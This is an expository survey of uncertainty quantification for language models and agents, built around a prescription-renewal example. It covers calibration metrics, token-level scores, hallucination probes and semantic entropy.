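# Matching the Unit of Measured Uncertainty to the Unit of Potential Harm

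## Units of uncertainty and units of harm

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the estimate is usually an uncertainty score, which should be high when an output is likely to be wrong, or a confidence score, which should be low. People use these scores to choose which outputs to check. Automated systems use them to choose when to stop, ask a question, or pass a decision to a person or a stronger model (deferral).

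Every uncertainty score applies to some unit of output. Researchers have computed scores for single words, sampled answers grouped by meaning, individual statements, an AI agent's actions and an agent's whole run. The unit of harm is the smallest thing that does damage if it is wrong. It can be a statement someone relies on, an action that takes effect, a plan whose parts combine badly, or something left out. A score estimates how likely its own unit is to be wrong, and this helps an overseer only if that unit is also the unit of harm.

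Most existing methods for measuring uncertainty were developed for question answering, where the short answer being scored was also what could mislead a reader. The unit of measured uncertainty therefore seldom differed from the unit of potential harm. The two can easily differ when a model writes long texts and takes actions in the world.

### From tokens to actions

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word: *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gives the example of "uncertainty" splitting into "un", "certain" and "ty". At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text so far. Software picks one token from that distribution and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is then the product of its token probabilities, as Sanz-Guerrero and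 von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_L \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The request is q, and the output consists of L tokens, w_1 to w_L. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, 0.68. Length alone lowers this product, so researchers often take its L-th root, which here is 0.88.

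These token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. A model may give a low probability to a true sentence because it could have phrased the same thing in several other ways. Other signals relate more closely to whether the text is true, though they involve tradeoffs. Verbal confidence is the probability of being right that a model states when asked. A consistency score measures how far repeated samples agree, and semantic entropy measures how widely they spread over distinct meanings. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other.

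An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. When the model writes a tool call, such as a function name with a patient number, a drug and a dose, the surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model as new text. An action is one tool call that the model commits to, with its arguments, or one message that it sends. A step is one turn of the loop and includes the model's reasoning, its action and the observation that comes back. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps from the request to the end of the run.

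The example that runs through the following sections is an agent that renews a prescription. A patient takes lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, at 10 mg a day. The agent reads her record, checks her medicines for interactions, writes a short summary into her chart and sends the order to the pharmacy. That makes four steps, each with one action, in one trajectory. The summary might run to 90 tokens, but it holds only five claims, a claim being a single statement that can be true or false by itself:

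- The patient takes lisinopril.
- Her dose is 10 mg once a day.
- Her last renewal was 90 days ago.
- Her blood pressure was under control at her last visit.
- Her other medicines do not interact with lisinopril.

### Measuring whether a score is any good

Testing a confidence score requires a set of outputs, each with its confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. Suppose a model has written 100 claims about doses. It gave 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are true. It gave the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those are true.

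Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. The claims at 0.6 are calibrated, because 24 out of 40 is 60%. The claims at 0.9 are overconfident, because only 80% of them are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. It sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

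$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here M is the number of bins, N is the number of outputs, and B_m is the set of outputs in bin m. For the dose claims, the result is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, which looks acceptable.

AUROC instead measures ranking, as the chance that a random correct case gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The same 100 claims give an AUROC of about 0.62, which is poor. Their confidence nearly matches their accuracy on average, but it does little to separate the true doses from the false ones.

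A more extreme case shows why both figures are needed. A model that attached a confidence of 0.72 to every claim would have an ECE of zero, since 72 of the 100 are true, but an AUROC of 0.5. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated and carry no information about which outputs are wrong. Conversely, adding the same amount to every confidence in a calibrated set makes them miscalibrated but leaves the AUROC unchanged. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is sensitive to both faults. It is about 0.20 for the constant-confidence model, where zero is perfect.

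Selective prediction uses the ranking to answer only when the system's confidence clears a threshold, and otherwise to abstain or defer. With a threshold of 0.8, the model in the example would keep 60 of its 100 claims and be wrong on 20% of those 60, compared with 28% if it kept all 100. Whether the lower error rate justifies 40 deferrals depends on how much harm an error would cause.

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. They argue that calibration matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time are not equally useful if only one of them assigns low confidence to its errors.

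All of these metrics assume a unit that can be judged right or wrong. That unit is obvious in multiple-choice tests but not in long texts, and agent runs raise further difficulties, which Lin and colleagues list metric by metric. ECE needs a verdict for every prediction, but halfway through a task there is often no way to tell whether a step was right. AUROC can reward a score that only tracks run length, since runs vary widely in length and longer ones may fail more often. The curves used to evaluate selective prediction assign no penalty to abstaining, but an agent that stops midway may leave half-finished work or an irreversible action, meaning one whose effect nobody can practically undo. An overseer therefore learns little from a report that a method "reaches an AUROC of 0.8" without knowing what the method was ranking.

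### Four ways for the prescription to go wrong

The renewal agent can do harm in at least four ways, and each has a different unit.

- **A wrong dose claim.** The summary gives her dose as 40 mg. The order itself is correct, but the next doctor to open the chart relies on the summary. The unit of harm is one claim out of five.
- **A wrong order.** The summary correctly gives 10 mg, and the tool call that goes to the pharmacy has 40 mg in its dose field. The unit of harm is an action.
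- **A duplicate order.** Earlier in the run the agent sent the order and got a time-out message instead of a confirmation. It later sends the order again. Each order is correct in itself, and the patient ends up with twice the supply. The unit of harm is the combined result of the plan.
- **A missing allergy.** The record lists an allergy to enalapril, a drug of the same class as lisinopril. The summary does not mention it, and every claim the summary does make is true. The unit of harm is an omission.

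The invented example has a real counterpart in Utah. In January 2026 the state began a program in which an AI system takes part in decisions on renewing prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program of its kind in the United States. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the plan for phasing out human review. Under the plan, physicians at Doctronic, the company that runs the system, check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require one. The pilot is still small. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests.

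A real renewal can go wrong in about as many different ways as the invented one. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the program, wrote in April that each refill calls for a fresh look at the dose, side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions. Some safeguards address particular failures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires patients to prove their identity, partly so that nobody can collect several refills through several accounts, and to photograph a label or bottle that shows the dosage. The system then looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database. But an identity check doesn't stop an agent from sending the same patient's order twice.

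The agreement also requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the system's acceptances and denials. These figures count one verdict per request. A high rate is reassuring about the decision to renew, but it would not show whether the remaining disagreements were over doses, interactions or something the system never asked about.

### Too fine and too coarse

Scores are too fine-grained when there are many of them and none measures uncertainty about the content that could cause harm. Token scores on the 90-token summary are a clear example. The wrong "40" may get a fairly low probability, but so will any word the model could easily have replaced with another. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, illustrate this with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", in which only the year is wrong (her physics prize came in 1903).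 In token-level scoring, "physicist" gets a moderate uncertainty score because it is a less predictable continuation, even though it is correct, and the scores on "was" and "a" are meaningless.

Whether a score is too fine depends on the harm, so even a score for something much larger than a token can be too fine. Suppose the agent orders lisinopril and then repeats the order, with a confidence of 0.98 each time. Both scores may be reasonable estimates of whether the drug, dose and patient are right, but neither measures the risk of ordering the drug twice, which is the danger here.

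A score is too coarse when it covers the harmful thing together with so much else that a reader can't locate the danger. Zhang and colleagues give their Marie Curie sentence an uncertainty of 0.52, but a reader could not tell from that number what to check. When the parts are scored separately, "Polish physicist" gets 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. These numbers are not independent evidence, because Zhang and colleagues use them to illustrate the case for their own method, which scores spans (short stretches of text that each carry one piece of information, close to what this report calls claims). But the problem is common enough in real output. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) shows an answer from a public test set in which only one of nine claims, a price of $1,699, is wrong.

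A coarse score that averages confidence across claims can make a summary look safer than it is. If four of the five claims in the prescription summary have confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the claim about the dose has a confidence of 0.60, the average is 0.91. An overseer who reviews only summaries that score below 0.9 would not see this one.

If a pharmacist can check a whole summary in a minute, a single coarse score that reliably picks out the bad summaries is enough, because the pharmacist will find the wrong dose unaided. Coarse scores are less useful when the text is long or the reviewer has little time, and making them finer requires measuring again at a smaller unit. Fine scores can be combined into a score for the whole, but this requires a rule for how their errors depend on each other. Lin and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated scores on the steps do not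 provide that rule.

A single score can be both too coarse and too fine. A confidence score for the action "send order" is too coarse to show whether the drug, the dose or the quantity is doubtful, and too fine to show that the order is a duplicate. The missing allergy fits neither description well. A score computed on the summary's words cannot cover the allergy, whatever the size of its unit, because the summary doesn't mention it. To catch the omission, a method would have to compare the summary with the record or estimate whether the summary is complete, which is different from estimating whether it is true.

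### The case for a new unit

Several researchers have argued that what we measure needs to change for agents, though they disagree about how. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues this most directly, noting that agents book flights, modify databases and issue commands that are hard to undo, while most research still scores one answer to one question. The paper calls for uncertainty estimates for each turn and for the whole trajectory, and gives a formal model that covers both. Only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks it surveys have a verdict for every turn, so there is little to test a turn-level score against.

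Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, had earlier criticized the form of the score more than its unit. Each answer usually gets either a single number or two, one for uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce and one for uncertainty inherent in the data. They argue that this division does not hold in conversation. If a patient with two blood pressure medicines writes "renew my blood pressure pills", a system that can ask which she means can easily resolve the ambiguity, but one that must answer at once cannot. They propose that agents ask, and then explain in words what remains uncertain and why. They concede that plain numbers work better when the recipient is another automated system that needs a threshold. This is a large concession for the oversight of agents, since software will often decide whether an order goes out or waits for a person.

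Oh and colleagues' proposal is the more useful of the two for choosing a unit, but it does not fully address harm. They ask that a trajectory's uncertainty predict its reward, which in most benchmarks is success or failure on the task. They themselves object that predicting failure alone reduces a structured process to a single judgment. A run can also succeed at the task and still cause harm. If the benchmark checks only that a correct lisinopril order reached the pharmacy, a run that sent the order twice counts as a success, and a score that predicted success perfectly would give that run high confidence.

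## Scores on single tokens

The uncertainty scores that need the least computation use the token probabilities a language model already produces, so software that can read them can score every position with almost no extra work. But an overseer usually wants one number for a sentence or a whole answer, and the rule for combining the token scores determines whether a dangerous token can be detected from that number.

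### From token probabilities to one number

The simplest combined score is the sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities p_i. Its L-th root, the length-normalised probability, equals the exponential of the average log-probability:

$$\bar{P} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i\Bigr)^{1/L} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

Perplexity, a common measure in language modelling, is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability, so it is low when the model is confident on average. Both scores look only at the tokens the model actually wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives. With V for the vocabulary and q for the request, the entropy at position i is

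$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \log P(v \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The entropy H_i is zero when one token has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The usual summaries for a whole output are the mean and maximum of the H_i.

All of these scores require the model's output probabilities, but many commercial services return only text. Entropy is the most demanding because it needs the full distribution at each position, not just the probability of the chosen token. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) rate the computing and memory needs of these scores as low, and none of the scores needs training data. Methods that sample several answers and compare them require a lot of computation.

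Suppose the renewal agent writes "The patient takes lisinopril at a dose of 40 mg every day" in the chart, when the real dose is 10 mg. Counting each word or number as one token, the sentence has twelve tokens. The model gave the "40" a probability of 0.60 and each of the other eleven 0.99. The table compares this sentence with another of the same length in which every token has a probability of 0.95. The entropies are in natural-log units and assume that a single alternative has all the remaining probability at each position.

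| Score | Dose sentence | Every token at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Sequence probability and its normalised version don't distinguish the two sentences. Averaging hides the doubtful token here, as it hid the doubtful claim in the prescription summary. Mean entropy is worse because it ranks the dose sentence as more certain. Only the lowest token probability and the maximum token entropy show that one position is in doubt. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports preliminary tests in which the maximum token entropy in a claim worked noticeably better than the average.

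The extremes have a different weakness, because any token can determine them, even a harmless one. If the model had split its probability evenly between "every" and "each", the lowest probability would be 0.50, although either word would be safe. No rule for combining tokens helps when the model is confidently wrong. If an outdated entry in the record lists 40 mg, the model may copy it with a probability of 0.99, and none of the five scores will reveal the error.

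### Doubt about facts, wording and order

A token's probability can be low for reasons unrelated to truth. Fadeeva and colleagues give the example of a biography. The model may divide its probability between mentioning the year of graduation and the field of study next, or between the words "art" and "painting" for the same field. It may also divide its probability among different fields, such as "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". All three kinds of uncertainty lower the token's probability, but only the last bears on whether the biography is true. In the dose sentence, a 60–40 split between "40" and "10" produces the same probability and entropy as a 60–40 split between "every" and "each". Claim-conditioned probability, a score on single claims, is meant to filter out the irrelevant uncertainty.

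The noise this adds can be severe. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, and labelled 15% of them false. Token likelihood and token entropy, calculated with the open model Llama3-8B, each reached an AUROC of only 0.57. At the best threshold for each score, 18% and 17% of the flagged units, respectively, were false, barely more than the 15% that flagging every unit would give. A method that scores only keywords, corrects for rare words and takes account of uncertainty in earlier tokens reached 0.78.

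These figures probably understate how well token scores can perform, because the model that supplied the probabilities had not written the text. Vashurin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for the same arrangement, because the scoring model might have generated something quite different. Token scores do better on a model's own long answers, but the results are still modest, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 in one set of tests described below.

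The signal also fades within an error. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used a public collection of model answers in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. For four open models, entropy separated the first token of a false passage from true tokens with an AUROC near 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the same passage was only slightly above 0.5. This makes sense because a model that has just invented a first name can continue to a plausible surname with low entropy. Averaging entropy over a false passage therefore dilutes the useful signal from its first token.

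Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, used the fact that errors come in runs. In the same collection, 90% of tokens that follow a false token are also false, compared with 0.6% of those that follow a true one. Itkin trained a small network to label whole sequences from 33 features per token, including overlap with the source document, contradiction with it, and how improbable each word was under an outside model. The network's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier that labeled each token separately. The network reads in both directions, so it needs the finished text. It would also raise many false alarms, because only 5.6% of tokens are false. Its F1, which balances precision and recall, was about 0.24 at the standard threshold.

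### Why length distorts the scores and their tests

Sequence probability falls with length, so a 90-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 scores 0.40 and looks less reliable than the dose sentence, which scores 0.54. Normalising for length removes this problem but makes an uncertain dose even harder to detect. If one token in that summary had a probability of 0.60, the normalised probability would fall only from 0.990 to 0.985.

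Vashurin and colleagues grouped results from question answering, translation and summarisation by output length and measured each score's prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the score is no better than chance at choosing which outputs to reject and 1 if it is ideal. The ratio for sequence probability fell from 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 on those longer than 210, and the ratio for mean token entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.17. The tasks also change with length, so length may not account for all of the drop. But the ratio for a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers only fell from 0.64 to 0.63 on the same outputs, which suggests that the long outputs were not simply harder to judge.

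Length can also bias the test. AUROC is calculated from answers labelled right or wrong, and the labels often come from a program that compares each answer with a reference. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap. Suppose the reference is "10 mg" and the model answers "The patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril once a day". The answer is correct, but its ROUGE-L score is 0.33, so the several studies that use a cut-off of 0.5 would mark it wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be low for a long answer, so the test counts it as detecting an error even though the answer is correct.

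Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that this is a general problem. Marking errors that are independent of the uncertainty score only add noise to the AUROC, but correlated errors make some methods look better than they are and others worse. They then tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models, with seven ways of marking answers. Under most of the marking methods based on word overlap or text similarity, answer length was competitive with real uncertainty scores. When language models did the marking, length came last. The language models also agreed best with human ratings of 450 of the answers. The study covers only short question answering, but it is a good reason to distrust older rankings that relied on ROUGE-L.

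When models reason at length before answering, their wrong answers are often longer, so length can be a useful signal as well as a nuisance. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results with and without a control for length. Its method projects the model's internal state at each token onto directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt, which shows where each kind of doubt arises. It then combines one reading from the end of the reasoning with the mean token entropy. On three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this combined score beat established methods both with and without the length control.

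### Token-level Bayesian estimates

Another way to separate harmless hesitation from ignorance is to ask whether slightly different versions of the model would agree. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, add small random changes to the weights of a model's attention layers, without any retraining, and compare the next-token distributions of the M altered copies. They split the uncertainty at each token into two parts:

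$$\underbrace{H[\bar{p}_i]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl[p_i^{(m)}\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{EU}_i}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here p_i^(m) is copy m's distribution over the next token, and the bar marks the average over copies. If every copy assigns 60% probability to "every" and 40% to "each", the average entropy equals the total and the epistemic part is zero. If some copies put nearly all their probability on "40" and others put it on "10", the epistemic part is large. Adding up the token scores gives a score for the whole response.

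On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the epistemic score reached an AUROC of 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B. Predictive entropy reached 0.58, log-likelihood 0.55, and the best competing method 0.76. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty added little, since the total and aleatoric scores both reached 0.82. The scores are sums, so they rise with solution length, which the main comparison does not control for. Some of the advantage may come from wrong solutions being longer.

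The results on biographies are less encouraging, and they are more relevant to a medical summary. Zhang and colleagues kept the half of the outputs that were most certain according to each score and checked their facts. Without selection, precision was 52%. Selecting by total uncertainty raised it to 60%, but selecting by the epistemic part lowered it to 45%, about the same as selecting by log-likelihood. In a test on mathematics, the scores also became less reliable as the problems got harder. The method is awkward for real-time use because it requires repeated passes through the model.

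### Flags during generation

Despite these weaknesses, token scores have the practical advantage of being available before the answer is finished. Software can check each score as its token appears, and can pause the model or look something up before the rest of the sentence builds on a mistake.

A live flag needs a threshold, and a threshold set on one kind of question may work less well on another. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For length-normalised probability on Llama-3-8B, the average gap on trivia questions was 3 percentage points when the threshold came from similar questions and 10 points when it came from school mathematics. GPT-4o-mini showed no such deterioration, but a prompt urging it to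 sound confident made its probability-based scores less effective.

Probes use more of the information inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The simplest version computes

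$$s_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where h_i is the activation vector at token i in a late layer, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. It runs alongside normal generation at negligible cost. For training labels, a stronger model with web search checked the names, dates and other details in long answers, and the full training set held about 25,000 samples. Each detail takes the highest score of any of its tokens, so one suspicious digit is enough to flag a date.

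On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the model's weights slightly reached 0.90. Perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy all scored about 0.71. The gap was wider on medical questions that the probes had not seen in training. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the true details, the better probe flagged 71% of the invented ones and token entropy flagged 24%. Entropy did better on short trivia answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. This fits the pattern that plain token scores work best when the answer is a few tokens long.

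Errors in the labels limit how far these numbers can be trusted. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in text, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. They consider the probes too unreliable for deployment. In a test where the model stopped and abstained as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold, meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

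Later work has tried to improve both the probe and the response to it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports better detection. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use one probe to locate each factual detail and another to judge it. When the second probe flags a detail, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. During training, they use further probes to reward good corrections. With the probes running, the trained Gemma-3-12B produced 58% fewer invented details than the original model without them. The original model with the same monitoring and corrections produced roughly 31% fewer, so much of the gain doesn't depend on the training.

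An overseer of a closed model cannot read its probabilities or activations, but can use a separate model to score its text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small detectors to mark the wrong tokens in finished mathematical solutions. On one benchmark, a detector with 0.6 billion parameters reached an F1 of 64% on flawed solutions, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger. The detector also raised more false alarms, flagging about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B.

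The wrong dose would be hard for the entity probes to catch. The probes are meant to detect details that don't exist or that the model made up, and Obeso and colleagues warn that the probes can miss false relations between real things. They also don't explicitly target text that contradicts a source document. Lisinopril is a real drug and 40 mg is a real dose of it. The error is in connecting that dose to this patient, and the evidence against it is in her record.

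## Semantic entropy of sampled answers

Semantic entropy is meant to measure a model's uncertainty about the content of an answer, without the uncertainty about wording that token scores also reflect. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. The unit of measured uncertainty is a whole short answer.

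### How the score is computed

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Sample M answers to the question x from one model, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Group the answers that entail each other in both directions, meaning that each logically implies the other. "5 mg" and "The usual starting dose is 5 mg" do so only as answers to the same question, so the software attaches the question to both before comparing them. A second language model judges entailment, and each new answer goes through a comparison with just one member of each existing group.
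3. Estimate the probability of each group, and take the entropy over groups.

The third step has two versions. The likelihood-weighted version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group C_k and divides by the total for all groups:

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k} P(C_k \mid x)\,\log P(C_k \mid x)$$

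The count-based version, also called discrete semantic entropy, replaces the first formula with the share of samples in the group, n_k/M. It needs only the text of the answers, not their probabilities.

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the usual starting dose of amlodipine, another blood pressure medicine. The right answer is 5 mg a day. The software samples ten answers, all worded differently, of which seven mean 5 mg and three mean 50 mg. Entropy over strings counts ten separate outcomes and equals ln 10, or 2.30 nats (natural-log units). Entropy over meanings counts only two, and the count-based version is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats. The likelihood-weighted version uses the probability of each answer. If each 5 mg answer has a probability of 0.06 and each 50 mg answer 0.02, the two groups have shares of 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.38 nats.

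The score would be the same whether the doctor saw a 5 mg answer or a 50 mg one, because it measures how much the model's answers to this question vary. It doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### The 2023 and 2024 results

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models, with ten samples per question. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. It did better than entropy over strings and better than asking the model whether its answer was true. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. They marked an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded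 0.3. Santilli and colleagues later showed that this kind of marking can distort comparisons between methods.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a larger test in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used six open models and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and arithmetic. The models answered in one sentence and without reference passages, because with the passages they made too few errors to study. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The count-based version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the likelihood-weighted one.

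### Fewer samples, or none

The main practical objection was that sampling five to ten answers takes about five to ten times as much computation as generating one. The count-based score is also crude when there are few samples. With two samples, it has only two possible values, 0 if the answers agree and 0.69 if they don't.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimate to reduce the number of samples needed. They start from a prior belief about how the model divides its probability among possible meanings, and update it with the number of sampled answers that have each meaning. They also use the probability of each sampled answer as a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is probably low even after a single sample. The software keeps sampling until its estimate is precise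 enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

On average, the Bayesian estimate needed 41% fewer samples than the 2024 method to reach the same AUROC. The advantage is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate reached an AUROC of 0.74 with two samples, compared with 0.67 for the count-based score. With five samples, the figures were 0.76 and 0.73. The Bayesian estimate requires access to output probabilities and a small set of questions for learning how many meanings to expect.

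Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed the need for repeated sampling at the time of use. They trained a linear probe to predict, from a model's internal activations on one answer, whether semantic entropy would be high or low. The training labels come from sampled answers, so nobody has to mark answers right or wrong. On kinds of question absent from the training data, these probes predicted errors better than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as full sampling. The activations carry some of this information at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer.

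### Where the method ranks now

Recent comparisons are less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets under one protocol, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the question-answering datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
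| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on correctness | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, beat semantic entropy on all four models. SelfCheckGPT also beat it on all four, using the same five samples. This may be partly because SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples support or contradict the answer the model gave, whereas semantic entropy ignores that answer. Surprisingly, a probe trained to imitate semantic entropy beat it by as much as 0.18, which may mean that the five-sample scores were noisy.

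The number of samples cannot fully explain the low figures. Ciosek and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B with five samples, and the count-based score reached 0.78 on TriviaQA. The average in *OpenHalDet* includes multiple-choice questions, where answers hardly vary in wording, so grouping them by meaning adds little. The two probes also had training data from the same datasets. Semantic entropy is therefore no longer a safe default for question answering, but its rank depends heavily on the questions.

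### Several right answers, and unclear questions

Sampled answers can vary widely in meaning even when all of them are correct. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may alternate between two correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how much this matters using 539 matched sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification.

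The study compared 16 methods on five models by their prediction rejection ratio. On questions with a single answer, semantic entropy scored 0.59 and came sixth. Every method did worse on questions with several valid answers, where semantic entropy came first with only 0.43. The score for probabilities that models stated when asked fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26. Semantic entropy was relatively robust to multiple valid answers, although it might have been expected to handle them worst.

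Vague questions, by contrast, make the scores too low. If a model is asked for the dose of a patient who takes two blood pressure medicines, it may assume the same medicine in every sample, and the entropy would be zero. Adding vague questions to the single-answer ones lowered the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.59 to 0.44. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate signal for ambiguity helps predict errors from semantic uncertainty scores. However, the models that supply this signal need training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear.

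The grouping step adds errors because many compatible answers are not equivalent. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s", which implies "in the early 20th century" but is not implied by it. The method puts the two answers in separate groups, which raises the entropy even though both may be right. Farquhar and colleagues show a similar case, in which the method wrongly flagged an answer as unreliable because some samples gave the year a television service was launched and others gave the exact date. Whether such a difference matters depends on the use. "5 mg" and "5 mg in the morning" are interchangeable for someone checking the size of a dose, but perhaps not for someone writing the label.

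### Errors that repeat in every sample

False alarms waste a reviewer's time, but errors that the score misses are more dangerous. If all ten samples give the amlodipine dose as 50 mg, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave 5 mg. The outdated 40 mg entry in the renewal example would have the same effect. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong.

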